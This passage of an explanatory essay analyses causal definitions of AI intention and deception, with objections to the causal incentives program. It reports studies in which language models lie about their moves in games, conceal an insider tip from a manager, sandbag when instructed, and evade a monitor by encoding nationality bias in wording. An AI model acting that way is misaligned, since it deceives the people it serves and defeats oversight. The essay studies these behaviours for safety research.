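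Their requirement is stricter than Ward's definition, though. They require a deceiver to mislead someone while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts, whereas Ward's definition also covers deceivers that are indifferent to the truth.

Summerfield and colleagues also criticise a study of "sandbagging", or strategic underperformance, by Teun van der Weij, Ward and others. The researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. Summerfield and colleagues object that the model may simply have been following instructions, as models tend to do. The same objection could also apply to the banana case, where the goal also came from the prompt.

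In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) cite Ward for their working definition of deception but leave out intention, because researchers have not settled whether intention is useful to apply to language models. They adapt a definition from the study of animal behaviour, under which a misleading signal is deceptive if the sender benefits when the receiver acts on it.

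Taylor and Bergen's experiment nevertheless comes close to Ward's test. They had 18 language models play simple games in which the model chose a move and sent the other player a message before that player moved. In one variant, the other player moved before the message arrived, so a lie could not affect the result. They ran each condition 144 times. Every model misreported its move in at least some conditions, and the models were generally more likely to do so when it could benefit them. Ward infers intention from the same kind of adaptation, but Taylor and Bergen measured that adaptation with control conditions and enough trials to estimate rates.

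In *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) also leave intention out of their definition, and they do not cite Ward when they set it out. They call a signal deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the signaller's own, responds rationally to that belief, and thereby benefits the signaller or could do so. This definition doesn't require establishing intention, but it still requires determining what the signaller believes. To distinguish deception from ordinary error, they look for false signals that become more likely as they become more useful (again a form of adaptation), recur in similar situations, and influence what the receiver does.

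Shkolnikov does not cite Ward either, but studies much the same question about reasons. In one experiment, a language model plays an automated trader that has bought shares after a confidential tip about a merger. A manager then asks whether the trader received any non-public information before the announcement. Both models tested leaned more towards concealing the tip when the manager did not already know about it, Gemma by 33 percentage points and Qwen by 13. This suggests that the chance to mislead the manager was part of the reason for concealment. But the effect depended heavily on wording, and shrank to 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen when the question was phrased negatively.

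Shkolnikov also asks where a deceptive strategy comes from. Telling the models to hide the source of the tip raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 48 points and Qwen's by 24, compared with giving them only a goal and circumstances that made concealment profitable. Ward's definitions do not distinguish goals that a system developed itself from goals it was given. Under them, GPT-4 counts as intending the user to say "banana" even though the researchers told it to pursue that outcome.

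A doctoral thesis by Cano Córdoba (2025), *Towards Responsible AI*, measures intention by degree. It calculates the lowest and highest probabilities of an outcome that any available policy could produce, then scores the agent's own policy by where its probability falls between the lowest (0) and the highest (1). The width of the range shows how much control the agent had.

In one example, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking its view. The car was programmed to hit the pedestrian if it could. Its intention score was 0.73, but its control over the outcome was only 0.18, too little to support a conclusion. Cano Córdoba then varied the conditions, for example by making the road less slippery or removing the truck. Over 21 versions of the accident, the car's average intention score rose to 0.84 and its control to 0.5, which was enough to count as evidence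 of intention. A reckless car that ignored pedestrians had an intention score of 0.53 after 100 versions, which was inconclusive.

Ward's definition has no such scale, but unlike this measure, it distinguishes aims from side effects. When Bob burns down his garage, no other choice of his would make the destruction of Alice's car more likely, so he would get the highest possible score for destroying the car.

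### Ward's present work

Ward now does mostly empirical and governance research. Besides the UK AI Security Institute, his former employers include the AI safety organisations Redwood Research and LawZero and the governance institute GovAI, according to MATS. As research director of Arrow, he is most interested in alignment science and in technical work that reduces public uncertainty about questions important for governance. The former includes research on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a harmful trait to study it. The latter includes his recent research on how long a task AI models can complete without writing out their reasoning. The areas of focus on his MATS profile include monitoring AI systems and evaluating what they can and tend to do, but not causal models.

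## What are the objections to causal games as a route to alignment?

Most of the objections concern the causal incentives program as a whole, and some come from its own members. They also apply to Ward's definitions wherever he relies on the program's diagrams. His behavioural test avoids some of these problems but faces the serious difficulty of establishing what a language model believes.

### Incentives that cannot be removed

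In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised three doubts about the program, though he called his thoughts half-baked. He expected most systems that people want to deploy to have some problematic control incentives, so a developer could not simply reject every design that has one. Safety would then depend on exactly how a system responds to its incentives, and researchers who understood that might no longer need a general framework. He also thought the method missed important incentives. If one system predicts the world and another chooses whatever actions the first predicts will go well, the pair has an incentive to manipulate the world, but the diagrams did not easily capture it. Christiano still favoured applying this kind of analysis to deployed reinforcement learning systems.

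Carey replied that he agreed on the facts but was more hopeful about the program. He accepted that nobody could remove control incentives over every variable. He aimed instead to take particular variables, such as a shutdown button or a person's values, and prove either how to remove the incentive or why that is impossible under realistic assumptions. A proof of impossibility would also be useful, because it would justify putting resources into other approaches. This is a sensible aim, but it means giving up on certifying a whole system from its diagram. Removing an incentive can also remove what makes a system useful, as happened in Sahbane and colleagues' number game.

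On the need for more detail, Carey said that the group had privately discussed more specific quantities, such as whether a particular decision causes a particular outcome. Ward's definition of intention is similarly specific, since it identifies which outcomes an agent chose its policy to bring about. But applying it requires either knowing the agent's beliefs and utilities or running a series of experiments on the agent. Either would provide much of the detailed knowledge that Christiano thought might make the framework unnecessary.

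Carey also agreed that an agent can have an incentive to influence a variable that doesn't contribute to its reward. The group was starting to study these "side-effect incentives", which it later called impact incentives. The robot vacuum cleaner has an impact incentive, but no instrumental control incentive, over the noise that wakes the neighbour. Ward's definition of intention deliberately excludes side effects, so a developer who wants to protect the neighbour has to look for impact incentives as well as intentions.

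The group also replied that extending the incentive concepts to several agents would deal with Christiano's pair of systems. Ward's 2022 paper made that extension, but a month later Kenton and colleagues wrote that a concept capturing the joint influence of such a pair still had to be developed.

### The actor and the critic

In 2019, Christiano had privately put a similar puzzle to the group about actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses an action (A), which affects the state of the world (S) and therefore the reward (R). The critic predicts the reward for each available action (Q). The actor tries to maximise the critic's prediction for the action it takes (Y). The critic tries to make that prediction match the actual reward, and its utility (W) falls as the error grows.

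```
A ───> S ───> R
│             │
v             v
Y ──────────> W
^
│
Q
```

A modeller who treats the critic as the only agent would conclude from the path test that the system has no instrumental control incentive over the state or the reward, because no path runs from Q through S or R to W. That conclusion is wrong, since engineers build these systems to obtain reward, which the systems do by changing the state.

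Kenton and colleagues attribute the mistake to leaving out the actor. In a setup where pressing a red button brings a reward and pressing a blue one does not, the trained critic predicts a reward for red, so the actor presses red. If somebody swaps the rewards and retrains both, the critic changes its predictions and the actor presses blue. If they swap the rewards but retrain only the actor, the critic's predictions stay the same and the actor still presses red. Because the critic adapts to the world and the actor adapts to the critic, the procedure in *Discovering Agents* classifies both as agents.

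This corrects the diagram but doesn't explain what the pair is trying to do, because the 2021 incentive concept applies only to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues also drew a coarser diagram in which one agent chooses A, A affects the state S, and S affects the reward R. In that diagram, the agent does have a control incentive over S and R.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, pointed out that Kenton and colleagues had not argued for the coarser diagram, and supplied an argument. They used causal abstraction, which tests whether a simple model is faithful to a detailed one. Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result into the simple model's terms should give the same probabilities as translating the intervention first and carrying it out in the simple model. They proved that the coarser diagram passes this test for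 an actor-critic system that makes one decision, and that the diagram's single agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward. The actor and critic therefore form a collective agent that pursues the reward, although neither does so individually.

The same approach can measure how far a group behaves like one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries would pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as an agent with its own goals. Under median voting, the prediction error was 88.6% lower than if they had assumed no change. It was 95.0% lower under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges voters for the costs their votes impose on others. When one randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 9.3% higher,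 so treating the countries as agents did not help.

This is a good answer to the original puzzle, though the proof covers only one decision and the modeller still has to propose the simple model. Under Ward's definition of intention, the actor in the detailed diagram does not intend the reward, because its objective depends only on the critic's prediction and guaranteeing the reward would not change its choice. The combined agent in the coarser diagram does intend the reward, so an analyst has to decide at which level to describe such a system before asking what it intends.

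### One diagram, two conclusions

Two people can also agree on a diagram and draw opposite conclusions about safety. Everitt and colleagues concluded from their diagram that a content recommender would have no incentive to change its user's opinions if it were rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Kenton and colleagues, including Everitt, later found that this depends on where the predictions come from.

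Suppose the developer trains the click predictor on past user data, as is common, and that posts that make users angry also get more clicks. The predictor gives those posts high scores, so the recommender learns to show them. If people reacted differently, the data and the predictor's scores would change, and the recommender would learn to choose other posts. The recommender's policy therefore adapts to the way its posts influence people, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a sign that it is influencing them in a goal-directed way. If the developer obtains the predictions in a way that excludes the posts' effects on users, the policy does not adapt and the original conclusion stands.

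The ordinary diagram is identical in the two cases. A mechanised causal graph shows the difference, because in the first case it contains this chain of rules:

```
how posts change opinions ──> how predicted clicks ──> recommender's
                              depend on the model      policy
```

Kenton and colleagues admit that the example "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis", including several published applications of it. They propose trusting the ordinary diagram only when the agents' policies are the only rules that depend on other rules, which they think is often a reasonable assumption. The recommender example suggests that it is less reasonable when developers train one component on data that another has influenced.

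Ward's path test for intention has the same weakness, since it uses the same diagrams. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* (2023), one of the group's online posts, also treats incentives and intentions as similar. It infers directly from a graph that a system may have an incentive, "or similarly, an intention", to manipulate its user's preferences. If a graph omits a dependence between rules, a missing path is not enough to rule out an incentive or an intention.

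The behavioural test is less vulnerable because it relies on what the system does, but the experimenter has to intervene at the right time. An experimenter who changed how users react before the data was collected could see the recommender learn a different policy. If the experimenter instead fixed the users' opinions after training, they would see no change in the policy and might wrongly conclude that those opinions had not helped shape it.

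### Finding agents in practice

In the comments on Kenton and colleagues' online summary of *Discovering Agents*, Carey argued that the paper did not give a full procedure for identifying agents. The method assumes that someone has already separated the variables from the rules that govern them. In a physical system, the modeller would have to decide what counts as a policy or as a representation of its effects. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that these questions have objectively right answers. He thought the definition revealed more about how hard it is to identify agents than about how to do it.

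Everitt agreed that the method relies on this division, but said it arises naturally when a situation repeats many times. A change in every round is then a change to a rule, and a change in a single round is a change to a variable. He argued that the reflex and the ant inherit their agency from evolution, which would have produced different behaviour in a different world, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He hoped to develop a separate notion of "proper agents", which can adapt without being redesigned or evolving again.

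Dividing a situation into rounds works less well for a system that learns within a round. Suppose a language model with fixed weights controls a character in a simulated world. If somebody lowers gravity, the model may notice and immediately move the character differently. A modeller who regards everything the weights determine as one fixed policy will say that the policy has not changed and that the model is not an agent, while one who regards the model's reasoning as a process that selects policies will say the opposite. Ward and colleagues' experiments on GPT-4 depend on the second view, because they treat a different reply to a different prompt as a change of policy.

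The choice of variables also matters. Zachary Kenton said in the same discussion that he expected a coarser set of variables would preserve whether a system contains any agents, but not how many it contains. The abstract of the published version, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, states that the algorithm discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The 2022 preprint's abstract lacked this qualification.

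Even with the variables settled, the experiments could take a very long time. Kenton estimated, without considering the matter in detail, that the running time would grow with the square of the number of variables. That is roughly the number of pairs to test, but for each pair the paper's basic algorithm may also have to try every combination of values of the other variables. Twenty variables with two values each form 380 ordered pairs, and each pair could require 262,144 combinations. The paper notes that more efficient algorithms exist for some cases, but they usually require further assumptions.

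Everitt said that the work's main value was conceptual, and that whether practical algorithms exist was "almost irrelevant". He later called this slightly too strong, but said that experiments that are possible in principle make informal arguments more precise, even if nobody can run them. The recommender example supports his view, since drawing the mechanised graph exposed a hidden assumption in the group's own safety argument without any experiment. But his claim is more modest than the paper's original promise to discover agents from empirical data.

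Another difficulty, raised by Jørgensen and colleagues, is that anything counts as an agent if one is free to choose its utility function. Suppose a rock gets a utility of 5 whatever happens. Every possible behaviour is then optimal, including lying still, so the rock is behaving rationally. This description yields no false predictions, but only because it yields no substantial ones. They therefore define a "non-trivial" agent as one whose behaviour also changes when the rules around it change. That excludes the rock, but a system whose behaviour changes for no purpose still qualifies, because any change is optimal when the utility is constant.

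Under Ward's formal definition, an agent with a constant utility function intends nothing. Both sides of his inequality are equal even when no outcome is guaranteed, so minimality leaves no outcome for the agent to intend. The same behaviour could therefore involve many intentions under one utility function and none under another. The proof that this definition agrees with the behavioural one avoids the problem because it assumes that a system switches when two policies tie, which rules out constant utilities.

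### What a language model believes

The Causal Incentives Working Group lists Ward's behavioural account of intention as applicable to language models. The account's two main assumptions are that the system responds optimally to every intervention and that the observer shares the system's causal model. Research on detecting deception gives reason to doubt that current models satisfy them.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples needed to test a deception detector. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something, and they cite Ward's full 2023 paper among their sources for this concept. To label an example as strategic deception, a researcher must make claims about the model's beliefs and goals. Smith and colleagues think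 this is difficult at best, and that there may be no definite answer about what current models believe or aim for.

One of their examples is a dog that whines at the door as though it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If the dog keeps whining, that is some evidence of a learned habit.

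Ward's definition does not distinguish these cases. If the dog stops whining once the door is open, it behaviourally intended the owner to open the door. The owner falsely believes that the dog needs the toilet, and the dog's behaviour does not show that it shares this belief, because it whines whether or not it needs to go. All three conditions for deception therefore hold, even if the dog has no idea that its owner has beliefs. This is a drawback for anyone looking for systems that plan to deceive, which are the ones most likely to evade other safeguards.

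A trained model can raise the same question. Smith and colleagues discuss one that summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which makes the decision. The researchers who built it used biased data that rewarded the model when applicants of certain nationalities were favoured, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to avoid the penalty by describing applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically. It may have been deliberately concealing its reasons or may just have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Kenton and colleagues' definition would count the training process as an agent, but that does not settle whether the finished model plans anything when it writes a summary.

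A further problem, according to Smith and colleagues, is that a prompt sometimes seems to change what a model believes and not only what it is willing to say. A model that contradicts its answer from another conversation may then be honest both times. This affects Ward's tests because an experimenter can usually guarantee an outcome or reveal a fact to a language model only by changing the prompt. If the new wording also changes the model's other beliefs, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of that outcome or fact. GPT-4's refusal to translate the dangerous text may be an example. Smith and colleagues still recommend putting a model into closely related scenarios and measuring how its actions change, which is also Ward's basic method, but they expect the results to need much more careful interpretation.

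*Robust agents learn causal world models* gives some reason for optimism. In it, Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that performs well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model of that environment. The closer the agent is to optimal, the more accurate its model must be.

The proof works by inferring an agent's model from its choices. Suppose an agent takes an umbrella whenever the chance of getting wet exceeds 0.5. An experimenter installs a sprinkler that soaks passers-by with probability *q*, tells the agent, and gradually raises *q*. If the agent starts taking the umbrella when *q* passes 0.375, it must put the chance of rain at 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. By repeating the experiment while setting other things by hand, such as a barometer's reading, the experimenter can find out which the agent treats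 as causes of rain.

This means that one of Ward's demanding assumptions helps to justify the other. If a system responds optimally to every intervention, it should have learned the true causal model, so its model will match that of any observer who also knows the true one. The theorem is compatible with Smith and colleagues' findings because it describes what a robust agent must be like and does not imply that any particular language model is robust. A model whose beliefs shift with the wording of a prompt may not be. The findings date from 2025, and more capable models may come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions.

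The theorem also leaves out the cases that matter most for intention. It covers decisions that affect the agent's utility without affecting anything else the utility depends on, as when taking an umbrella does not change the weather. Ward is mainly interested in agents that obtain utility by changing something else first, such as another person's decision. *General agents contain world models* (2025), a follow-up by Richens, David Abel and others, does cover agents whose actions change their environment. It shows that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict the effects of its actions. But the proof assumes that the agent can observe the complete state of its environment, and a language model in conversation cannot observe what the other person believes.
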